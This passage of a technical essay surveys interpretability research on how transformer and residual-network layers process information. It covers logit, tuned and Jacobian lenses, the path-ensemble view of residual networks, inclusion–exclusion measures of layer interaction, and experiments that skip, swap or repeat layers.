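The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Even readable predictions can be biased. Averaged over many texts, the lens's probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode tokens using the wrong probabilities. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160m and Pythia-12b, a model 75 times as large, differ by 0.0068 bits.

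Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later updates need not average to zero, as Greff's condition would require, so leaving them out can shift every prediction. The coordinates also drift with depth, so the output matrix may misread an early state. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens = W norm(A_l x_l + b_l)

The model stays frozen while training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, rather than to the correct next token. This keeps the lens from learning facts about language that the model never learned.

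In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens and was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions of the state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the state inside the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410m, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's. In Pythia-160m, changes to the state also tended to push the outputs of the lens and the model the same way. This agreement was stronger in later layers, and stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

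The fitted matrices also provide evidence about whether groups of variables can persist from layer to layer. In Pythia-12b, a lens fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. After Belrose and colleagues removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4, the covariance of the states, which records the entries that tend to vary together, also changed smoothly with depth. The coordinates that carry the prediction therefore seem to rotate slowly. This is encouraging for aggregation, but the evidence covers only the states, and the rule that acts on them can still change from layer to layer.

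### What a converging readout leaves open

Part of the tuned lens's convergence is automatic, because every layer's lens is trained to predict the final output and nothing is left to predict after the last layer. The logit lens involves no fitting, but it also matches the model's output at the last layer by definition. The random walk described above would show the same orderly convergence. Its current position is the best guess of where it will end, so the expected error falls at every step and reaches zero, even though the last step is as large as the first. Yet two walks that take the same random steps from different starting points stay equally far apart, whereas settling in Simon and Ando's sense means that such differences shrink. Testing whether they shrink in a transformer requires disturbing the state and tracking the disturbance through later layers.

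Probabilities can also stay almost constant while the state changes. If one token's score lead over another grows from 5 to 10, its share of their combined probability rises only from 99.3 to 99.995 per cent. The state can change even more along directions that hardly affect the scores. The stream also supplies information to later tokens through attention, in addition to predicting the next token. *Future Lens* (2023), as summarised in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), found information about tokens several positions ahead in a single state, and a readout of the next token does not show when that information settles.

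The layer at which the readout stops changing still reflects how difficult an example is for the model. Belrose and colleagues define a text's prediction depth as the number of layers after which its top-ranked token no longer changes. In Pythia-12b, examples with a greater prediction depth tended to take longer to learn during training, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on eleven tasks. Prediction depth marks when the answer becomes fixed, which can be well before the state stops moving.

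### Early guesses and their replacement

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to count how often later layers overturn early predictions. They gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, but only about a third of the final predictions came from that group. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of the first-layer guesses from that group and nearly all the guesses of rarer tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that the model later replaces roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its guesses across the early layers.

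Gupta and colleagues describe the model as guessing common tokens in the early layers and then refining the guess, but it is uncertain how much of the early guess comes from the model rather than the lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, which they attribute to that lens reading early states poorly. But a fitted lens with little information does best by predicting average word frequencies, and its constant b_l can supply these without using the state. As a check, they trained a lens in which the word "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual, and it was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This weakens the concern that the frequencies come from the lens, but the check covered only one word.

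A guess based on word frequencies fits Greff's condition of unbiasedness well, because it is right on average over all texts, though wrong for most individual ones. But if later layers replace four out of five of these first guesses, they supply most of the information about the answer. The condition is too weak to distinguish this case from one where later layers refine a first estimate that was already nearly right.

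The number of layers a token takes to reach the top rank also varies widely. Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" first did so at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact whose answer took three tokens, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the model has written the first. If the hidden states vary as much as these readouts do, tokens in an ordinary transformer settle at different times, as they do in Huginn.

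One of their experiments does not use a lens. They took the state at the last position while a model processed a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. After an insertion in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, presumably because later attention layers read the multiple-choice question again. After a late insertion, it answered "positive" or "negative". This is direct evidence that the effect of a disturbance can fade across a transformer's layers, but the experiment tests only one coarse property of the state, the type of answer it leads to. A late disturbance also has fewer layers in which to fade.

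Later layers don't always give better predictions. Danny Halawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that misleading examples in a prompt can make a model's final answer worse than one read from an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The later layers' predictions still moved towards the model's final output, but that output followed the misleading examples.

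### Whether harder inputs use more layers

If layers refine an estimate, a harder question should take more of them. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories. In an easy story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to infer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Harder stories chain up to ten such relations. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one pass through the layers. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know when the answer was already readable, rather than what the state would become after further processing.

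In all the pretrained models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answers to easy stories began to emerge several layers before answers to hard ones. In most of the smaller models, answers began to emerge at the same layer regardless of the chain's length, and accuracy was poor throughout.

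The lens covers only the last token, so Curth and colleagues also traced how information moved between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, and then restored the original state at one token and one layer. If the original answer came back, that state must have carried information about the relation. In longer stories, information about a relation generally spread to later tokens at an earlier layer, so combining the relations used more of the model's depth. Csordás and colleagues, using less tightly controlled tasks, had found no such adaptation in 2025.

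Training on the task made the difference clearer, but the kind of training mattered. Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to frozen weights, here only in the attention layers. Both kinds of model learned the task and used more layers to combine information in longer stories. Measured with the logit lens, however, only the fully finetuned models reached harder answers at later layers, while the LoRA models reached answers at about the same depth for every chain length.

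In the process, the fully finetuned models lost their general ability to model language, and their accuracy fell on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept their accuracy on these stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth for the chains it has seen has no layers left for longer ones. The same limit affects aggregation, because if a hard input needs several extra layers to reach an answer, a network of fixed depth has that many fewer layers left in which anything can settle.

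Even the readable answer was often still changing at the last layer. In almost all the pretrained models, the probability of family words dipped in the last few layers, and the predictions became more spread out again. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on up to 50 per cent of ten-relation stories at intermediate layers, but on only 10 per cent at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank. This may be partly because the stories lacked the chat format its developers had trained it on. But the dip occurred in nearly every model, and Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be adjusting the model's confidence.

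### The Jacobian lens

A newer method replaces the fitted matrix with a measured one. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the Jacobian lens uses the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer l. It averages this derivative over many prompts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones, to give a matrix J_l:

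Jacobian lens = W norm(J_l x_l)

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. In the two-number example with five steps left, J would keep 90 per cent of the sum and 3 per cent of the difference. The Jacobian lens therefore gives almost no weight to a component that is about to die out, whereas the logit lens gives it full weight. A tuned lens could still use such a component if it correlated with the final answer.

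*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the true derivative varies with the prompt and the position, so the average, J_l, may fit no particular prompt very well. The lens's readings are also limited to single tokens. Barez and colleagues report that the readings are noisy in early layers and merge with the output in late ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the depth. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides one of the new variants, the R-lens, for eight models. The R-lens changes how the derivative passes backwards through the network.

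Some prompts require an intermediate step that the model never writes down, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that on these prompts the tuned lens tends to jump ahead to the final answer instead of showing the intermediate concept. Its smooth convergence can therefore hide a switch from one concept to another. Similarly, multilingual models pass through an English-like representation before they produce the target language, according to work cited in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The country and the English word are intermediate results that later layers turn into the answer, not rough versions of it, so at least some of the depth goes into building new representations rather than correcting a single estimate.

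## A residual network as a collection of paths

The differential-equation and refinement readings both follow one state through the layers in order. In a third reading, the order matters much less. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write out the whole network as a single expression. For an input x and three residual blocks, the successive states are

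after block 1: x + f_1(x)

after block 2: x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

after block 3: x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) + f_3(x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)))

The input x appears twice in the first line, four times in the second and eight times in the third. Each appearance starts one path to the output, and a path either enters or skips each block. One of the eight paths skips every block, three enter one block, three enter two, and one enters all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network of n blocks has 2^n.

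The unraveled view treats a residual network as a collection of paths. If the paths work more or less separately, the network resembles an ensemble, which averages the answers of many different models. Adding layers would then mainly add members to the ensemble, and the layer index would be a poor measure of time.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, which has 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. They also deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. The residual network's accuracy hardly changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that alter the size of the state, and even then it fell only modestly. In the path view, deleting a block removes half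 of the residual network's paths and leaves the rest intact, while deleting a VGG layer breaks that network's only path.

Next they deleted several random blocks at once. The error rose smoothly from about 6 per cent with no blocks missing to about 20 per cent with ten missing, and with twenty missing the network did very badly. Ten deletions leave 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, or about a thousandth. (The paper mistakenly gives roughly a millionth.) Short paths survive at a higher rate than this average. After d deletions, the share of paths through k blocks that survives is C(n − d, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. Ten deletions therefore leave 34 per cent of paths through 5 blocks, 8 per cent of paths through 11 and 1.5 per cent of paths through 17.

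Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly. Greff and colleagues point out that the swaps took place only within a stage, so on their account no block moved to a different level of representation.

One would expect a smooth decline from either an ensemble or refinement. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) compares the two accounts and notes that removing a block should do little harm if each block makes only an incremental change. Greff and colleagues also question how, on the ensemble account, a block can still work in a subnetwork that gives it different inputs. Counting the surviving paths doesn't explain this. A possible explanation is that the blocks of a stage all work on the same features, so that removing one gives the next a slightly rougher version of its usual input.

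### Short paths and the gradient

C(54, k) paths enter exactly k of the 54 blocks, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27. More than 95 per cent of the paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks. To find out which lengths matter for training, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network, then passed the gradient back through the updates of k random blocks and through only the skip connections of the others. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied its size by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths.

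A simple model gives nearly the same range. If each block on a path multiplies the gradient by β, the paths of length k have a total weight of C(54, k)β^k, which peaks at a length of about 54β/(1 + β). For β = 0.25, the peak is near 11 blocks, and nearly all the weight lies between 5 and 17.

The multiplication assumes that the gradients from paths of equal length point the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of paths, and the peak would move to about 3 blocks. Short paths dominate in either case, but the range of 5 to 17 blocks depends on the assumption.

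Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derive the same fraction, β/(1 + β), for very deep networks. They use a model from the physics of disordered magnets and treat each unit as switching on or off at random, so the result applies only roughly to real networks. In their analysis, β grows during training, which shifts the weight towards longer paths. However, Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient in a trained network still came through short paths.

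They also trained a network that used only 23 random blocks for each batch of images, so that the average path crossed 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for the full network, not a statistically significant difference. The longest paths are evidently unnecessary for training. But every batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence, so the experiment does not show that a shallow network would do as well.

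Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested that more directly by placing several update functions side by side in each block. With about 1.7 million parameters in every case, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42 per cent, close to the 6.37 per cent of a 110-layer residual network. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37 per cent, even though its three blocks give 2^69 paths by the same way of counting, compared with 2^54 for the 110-layer network. For these small images, then, six blocks in sequence nearly matched the 110-layer network, but the extra paths did not compensate for having only three blocks.

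### Why the output is not a sum over paths

The main objection to the unraveled view is that a later block acts on the sum of everything before it. Suppose two blocks each square their input, and the input is 1. The first block adds 1, which makes 2, and the second adds 4, which makes 6. If the four paths contributed separately, each would give 1 (skipping both blocks, the first block alone, the second alone, and both in sequence), for a total of 4. The missing 2 is the cross term in (1 + 1)², which belongs to no single path.

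Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, checked this on ResNet-18, which has eight blocks. They ran all 256 subnetworks formed by keeping or skipping each block and averaged their outputs. The top class in the average matched the full network's for only 0.6 per cent of images. For ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks and 65,536 subnetworks, the figure was 2.5 per cent.

Linear blocks do split exactly. If f_1(x) = A_1x and f_2(x) = A_2x, the output is

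(I + A_2)(I + A_1)x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x

with one term for each path. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extend this to nonlinear blocks by means of Taylor expansions, but in general a remainder is left over however many terms one includes. The gradient is an exception. It depends on the product of the layer Jacobians, (I + J_n)…(I + J_1), where J_i is the Jacobian of block i's update, and this product expands into exactly 2^n terms. Veit and colleagues' gradient measurements therefore concern genuine parts of a sum. Still, each J_i depends on a state that all the earlier blocks helped to produce, so even these paths are not independent.

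Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, split a transformer without MLPs exactly into a sum of paths that, at each layer, either go through one attention head or skip the layer. The paths still interact, because the attention weights depend on the full state, and the sum is no longer exact once MLPs are added. Having several heads per layer also makes the average path longer. With H heads in each of L layers, it goes through attention in LH/(H + 1) layers, or about 11 in a 12-layer model with 12 heads.

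Dong and colleagues argue that transformers rely mostly on short paths. They prove that attention without skip connections or MLPs can make all the token vectors identical within a few layers, which suggests that long paths preserve little of the difference between tokens. But the collapse is this fast only because each layer receives tokens that earlier layers have already made more alike. Skip connections prevent that, so the proof does not directly apply to long paths in a residual network.

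Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a formal version of the ensemble view that takes the nonlinearity into account. They multiply every update by a factor λ and expand the result:

output = x + λ Σ_i f_i(x) + λ² Σ_(i<j) f_j′(x) f_i(x) + terms in λ³ and higher powers

Here f_j′(x) is the Jacobian of block j's update at the original input. The term for a pair of blocks is the later block's Jacobian multiplied by the earlier block's update, whereas a literal path through both blocks would give f_j(f_i(x)). In the squares example, the expansion is 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³, which gives the correct output of 6 when λ = 1. Terms that involve three or more blocks contain higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn find these terms much harder to interpret. They describe the sum as a hierarchy of ensembles, but acknowledge that the analogy is not exact because the members share weights.

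A network of 100 blocks has 100 terms for single blocks, 4,950 for pairs and 161,700 for triples. If every term had size 1 before scaling and the same sign, the totals would be about 1, 0.5 and 0.16 with λ = 1/100, and about 10, 50 and 162 with λ = 1/√100. Dherin and Munn trained such networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation. Training failed with λ = 1. Accuracy was 87.5 per cent with λ = 1/100 and 89.0 per cent with λ = 1/√100, the latter matching a network with normalisation. Terms for several blocks can contribute more in the more accurate of these two networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocks contribute separately.

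### What layers produce only together

There is an exact way to divide up the output, though its parts are not paths. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, run a group of layers in every possible combination, skipping the others each time. Let F_12(h) be the state after both of two layers, F_1(h) and F_2(h) the states after only one of them, and h the state at the start. What the two layers produce only together is

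F_12(h) − F_1(h) − F_2(h) + h = f_2(h + f_1(h)) − f_2(h)

This is the change that the first layer causes in the second layer's update. In the squares example it is 4 − 1 = 3, and adding it to the starting value and the two separate updates gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. For three layers, the corresponding term is the state after all three, minus the states after each pair, plus the states after each single layer, minus h. This method, called inclusion–exclusion, works for any number of layers. Kim and Lim call the result the connected component. They divide its length by the length of the update that the last layer makes after all the others have run.

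Suppose that each of two layers adds 0.1h, a tenth of whatever it receives. Together they give 1.21h, and each alone gives 1.1h, so the joint part is 1.21h − 1.1h − 1.1h + h = 0.01h. The second layer's actual update is 0.11h, so the normalised value is 0.09. If each layer instead adds all of what it receives, the joint part is 4h − 2h − 2h + h = h, the second update is 2h, and the normalised value is 0.5. Larger updates thus make the layers depend on each other more. (In a transformer, two layers of this kind would score zero, because normalisation removes a change that only makes h longer.)

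Kim and Lim measured seven language models with released training checkpoints: five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. They used Wikipedia text and every window of two to six adjacent layers. A six-layer window requires 64 partial runs. The table gives the normalised values for three of the models at the start of training (or the earliest released checkpoint) and at the last checkpoint they used.

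| Model | Checkpoint | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | first | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | last | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | first | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | last | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | first | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | last | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

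The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and window size. The smallest increase was a factor of 1.62, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1.4B, the value barely changed until the model had been trained on about 2 billion tokens.

To test whether the joint part matters, they subtracted it from the residual stream just after the last layer of the window and ran the rest of the model. For a pair of layers, this leaves h + f_1(h) + f_2(h), so both layers still contribute, but the second layer's output doesn't depend on the first's. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Removing the joint part did more damage than removing the random vector in all 35 cases. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 6.6 for pairs and by 809 for windows of three, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 for the random vector. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B,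 where the factors for windows of four were 1.10 for the joint part and 1.04 for the random vector.

The control is weak because a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to almost everything the later layers respond to. An equally long piece of any real update would probably also do more damage than the random vector. The experiment shows that the joint part is not noise, but not that it matters more than the layers' separate contributions.

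The normalised value can also exceed 1 because, as Kim and Lim stress, it is not a fraction of the update. For a window of k layers, the joint part combines 2^(k−1) versions of the last layer's update, half of them with a minus sign. If these versions had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the value would be about 1.4 for pairs and 5.7 for windows of six. So although the value in Pythia-6.9B is 1.40 for windows of six and 0.54 for pairs, this does not show that the longer windows are more tightly linked. The increase during training for a given window size is a more meaningful comparison.

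A more serious problem is that most of these partial states never occur in normal use. Yan and colleagues applied inclusion–exclusion to whole image classifiers and found that the joint parts, summed over all sets of a given size, are largest for sets of about 5 of the 8 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 of the 16 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, sets of four to six blocks accounted for 72 to 75 per cent of the total, measured by squared size. But they would account for 72 per cent even if the outputs of the 256 subnetworks were unrelated random numbers. The pattern may therefore reflect how erratically a network behaves with blocks removed more than how the blocks of an intact network work together.

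The Pythia-6.9B results call for similar caution. When Kim and Lim removed whole layers from this model, perplexity rose by a factor of about 250 in the worst of the four three-layer removals they list. Subtracting only what three layers produce together raised it more, by a factor of 809. Part of that damage probably comes from the strange state that the subtraction leaves behind. The results for pairs are the least exposed to this problem, because they require skipping only one layer at a time.

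Finally, Kim and Lim tested only adjacent layers. Distant layers may depend on each other less, or the dependence may vary with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that skipping a single layer of a transformer affected later computations less when the layer was in the second half of the network than when it was in the first.

### Independent layers and weakly coupled variables

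Even with these limits, the pair results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the layers of a trained language model are nearly independent. In Pythia-6.9B, skipping one layer typically changes the next layer's update by about half of that update's length. This is compatible with the deletion experiments, in which networks managed without a block, perhaps because its update was small or because other blocks did similar work. Independent layers are also not always dispensable. In Pythia-1B, removing the adjacent pair with the smallest joint part raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing the pair with the largest raised it only to 91.

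A weaker form of the ensemble view can still hold, in which layers average out their errors. Liu and colleagues inferred this averaging from how loss falls with depth. If each of N layers approximates the same transformation with its own error, the typical error of the average shrinks as 1/√N, and a loss that depends on the squared error falls as 1/N. The errors must be unrelated, but the layers can still respond to one another.

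Liu and colleagues also allow for several groups of layers with different functions, using Pythia-12b and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" as an example. They garbled the building's name, then restored single states from a normal run to see which ones brought back the answer, "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the building, and the later group seems to pick out the city. Averaging could take place within each group while the second group depends on the first.

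Independence between layers differs from the weak coupling in Simon and Ando's theory, which concerns groups of variables. The four-state chain has weakly coupled groups, yet its steps depend heavily on one another. If all the walkers start in state 1, the first step moves 31 per cent of them out of that state. The second step lowers the share there by only 12 percentage points, because some walkers return from state 2. These two steps score 1.52 on Kim and Lim's measure, higher than pairs of layers in any of their language models.

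Aggregation needs this kind of dependence. If every layer added the same vector whatever state it received, the measure would be zero, but differences between starting states would never die out, as with two random walks that take the same steps. A high value can come either from a disturbance that is dying out or from one layer building a new result on another's. The measure also does not show whether the entries of the residual stream form weakly coupled groups, because the method switches whole layers on and off rather than separating groups of entries.

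## Skipping, swapping and repeating layers in trained transformers

Veit and colleagues deleted and swapped the blocks of an image classifier. Others have since done the same to language models, which tolerate it surprisingly well. Some of this tolerance follows from small updates alone, whatever the layers compute. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the state by I + A and the next by I + B:

normal order: (I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

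first layer skipped: I + B

layers swapped: (I + A)(I + B) = I + A + B + AB

Suppose two linear residual layers multiply a vector by I + A and then by I + B. Skipping the first layer changes the result by A + BA, which is about the size of A, while swapping the layers changes it by BA − AB. If A and B each change a vector by at most 5 per cent of its length, skipping changes the result by up to about 5 per cent of the input's length, and swapping by at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. For example, let the first layer add 0.05q to p and the second add 0.05p to q, starting from p = q = 1. The normal order gives p = 1.05 and q = 1.0525, and the swapped order gives p = 1.0525 and q = 1.05. Without the first layer, p stays at 1.

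The damage from a longer rearrangement is roughly the sum of such differences, one for each pair of layers whose relative order has changed. Exchanging two layers that are three places apart reverses the order of five pairs, and reversing a run of ten layers reverses all 45. A random order reverses half the pairs on average, so it should do less damage than a full reversal. This approximation holds whether the layers solve a differential equation, refine an estimate or form separate paths, so tolerance of a single swap is weak evidence for any of the three.

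In real layers, a small update can still depend strongly on its input. Kim and Lim found that skipping a layer of Pythia-6.9B typically changes the next layer's update by about half its length. Suppose that running the later layer first changes the earlier layer's update by the same proportion, that the two updates are equally long, and that all these changes point in unrelated directions. A swap then shifts the state by about 0.7 of an update's length and a skip by about 1.1, so swaps should still be milder than skips, but not by a factor of ten.

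### One layer at a time

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. When the change was outside the first and last layers, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their top predictions without retraining. Swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, but any small updates would nearly commute.

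The first layer is an exception in every model. Deleting or swapping it leaves the predictions spread over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues suggest it is part of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Belrose and colleagues had also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other hardly raised perplexity. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though not in GPT-2.

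Combining these results with other measurements on 16 models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens and join fragments into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the layers build up features of meaning. A simple classifier that reads the state can tell the two senses of "bank" apart best around the middle of the network, when the logit lens still shows no confident prediction.
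3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many MLP neurons that each favour certain tokens appear, and together they narrow down the prediction. They are most common at about 85 per cent of the depth.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them and remove unlikely candidates.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and individual tokens may go through the stages differently. If the stages are real, the update rule changes in kind as well as in detail from one stage to the next. A 32-layer model would then have an average of eight layers in each of the four stages, so anything that has to settle under one stage's rule would have only about eight layers to do so.

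Lad and colleagues also applied each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident, and scores on standard tests improved when the block lay at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth. This is consistent with layers refining the prediction, but they seem to keep pushing it in the same direction rather than converging, since a layer that had already corrected an error would change little when applied again.

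### Rearranging the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the 32-layer Llama2-7B and to BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They left the first and last few layers alone and changed progressively more of the middle layers. For Llama 2, they scaled the scores on each test so that random guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1, then took the median across tests. Llama's weights stayed fixed, but the standard BERT tests include some retraining, which gave BERT a chance to adapt to the changes.

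Skipping the middle layers reduced performance gradually, and running them in reverse or random order reduced it more slowly, so the layers still contribute when they receive unfamiliar inputs. Random order worked better than reverse order, as expected from the number of layer pairs each puts out of order. The pattern for skipping was similar in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in order.

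In another version, all the middle layers received the same input, and the next layer received the average of their outputs. This did better than skipping the middle layers but worse than reversing them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because averaging the outputs of M layers also divides their summed update by M. Sun and colleagues then fed the average back into the same layers, for three passes in total, which was among the least harmful changes. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as one would expect if the extra passes mainly restore the length lost by averaging.

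Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one was by far the worst change. Performance soon fell to chance, well below the result of skipping those layers. If the copies all push the state in the same direction, their updates add up instead of partly cancelling, and the state moves much further than it would with the original layers. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the copies drove the state out of the range that the middle layers normally share.

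If the middle layers were steps of one smooth, unchanging rule, copies of the centre layer should have worked almost as well as the originals. The result also counts against the idea that the layers refine their input through interchangeable corrections. The layers could still follow a rule that changes slowly with depth, because the centre layer might then be able to replace its neighbours but not a layer ten places away. Repetition alone does not explain the result, since the looped average also applies one fixed rule several times and works better. Averaging keeps what the layers have in common and shrinks the rest, which fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that layers average out one another's errors.

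Layer order mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for science questions that require reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a shopper buys three sets of clothes. The version with parallel layers set up every multiplication correctly but gave 3 × 42 as 142 and 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Its total was 192.50 instead of 243. Scores on common-sense tests fell less, so Sun and colleagues suggest that some step-by-step reasoning takes place within a single pass through the layers.

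Trained transformers do not tolerate every reordering of their layers. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LAYERSHUFFLE*, shuffled all the layers of an image transformer, including the first and last, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6 per cent to below 1 per cent. After they retrained the model with a new random order for every batch, it scored 62.8 per cent in random orders and 75.2 per cent in the original one. Layers can therefore learn to work in any position, but the model becomes considerably less accurate.

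The distance between swapped layers also matters during training. *SkipPipe* (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025) divided a small 12-layer language model into six stages of two layers each. Swapping two neighbouring stages hardly affected the training loss, while swapping distant stages or several pairs did more harm.

### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

A model can give the same answer after a skip either because the later layers make up for the missing update or because they never needed it. To distinguish these cases, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compares the later updates with and without the skipped layer. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally, run it again without layer s, and compute for each later layer l

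change(s, l) = ‖f_l(x_l) − f_l(x̄_l)‖ / ‖f_l(x_l)‖

where the double bars denote the length of a vector and x̄_l is the state that reaches layer l in the second run. A value of 0 means that the layer adds exactly what it would have added anyway. For neighbouring layers, this is the quantity that Kim and Lim measured for pairs. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over tokens and prompts, so that they do not miss layers that matter only occasionally.

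In a test of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed many later updates. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for the output. The late layers thus seem to make important contributions that depend little on one another.

Several other measurements change near the same point. The updates become much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. For most of the first half, the updates point partly against the current state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, they point partly along it. The logit lens prediction also begins to approach the final one near this point, in both its probabilities and its top five tokens.

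Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on them, unless it was one of a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half refines the next-token prediction and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

But a layer that corrects errors must change its update when the error changes. Suppose a quantity starts 8 away from its target and each layer halves the distance, so the updates are −4, −2 and −1. Without the first layer, the next two add −4 and −2 instead of −2 and −1, and the measure is 1 at both. If each layer shrinks the distance by only 2 per cent, the measure is about 0.02. Low values in the second half therefore suggest that the late layers add separate contributions to the prediction, rather than settling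 quickly by removing whatever error remains.

This inference is not conclusive, because the measure is not adjusted for the size of the skipped update. Late updates are small compared with the residual stream, so removing one hardly changes the next layer's normalised input. Late layers could be as sensitive as early ones to a disturbance of the same relative size and still score lower.

### Harder problems and deeper models

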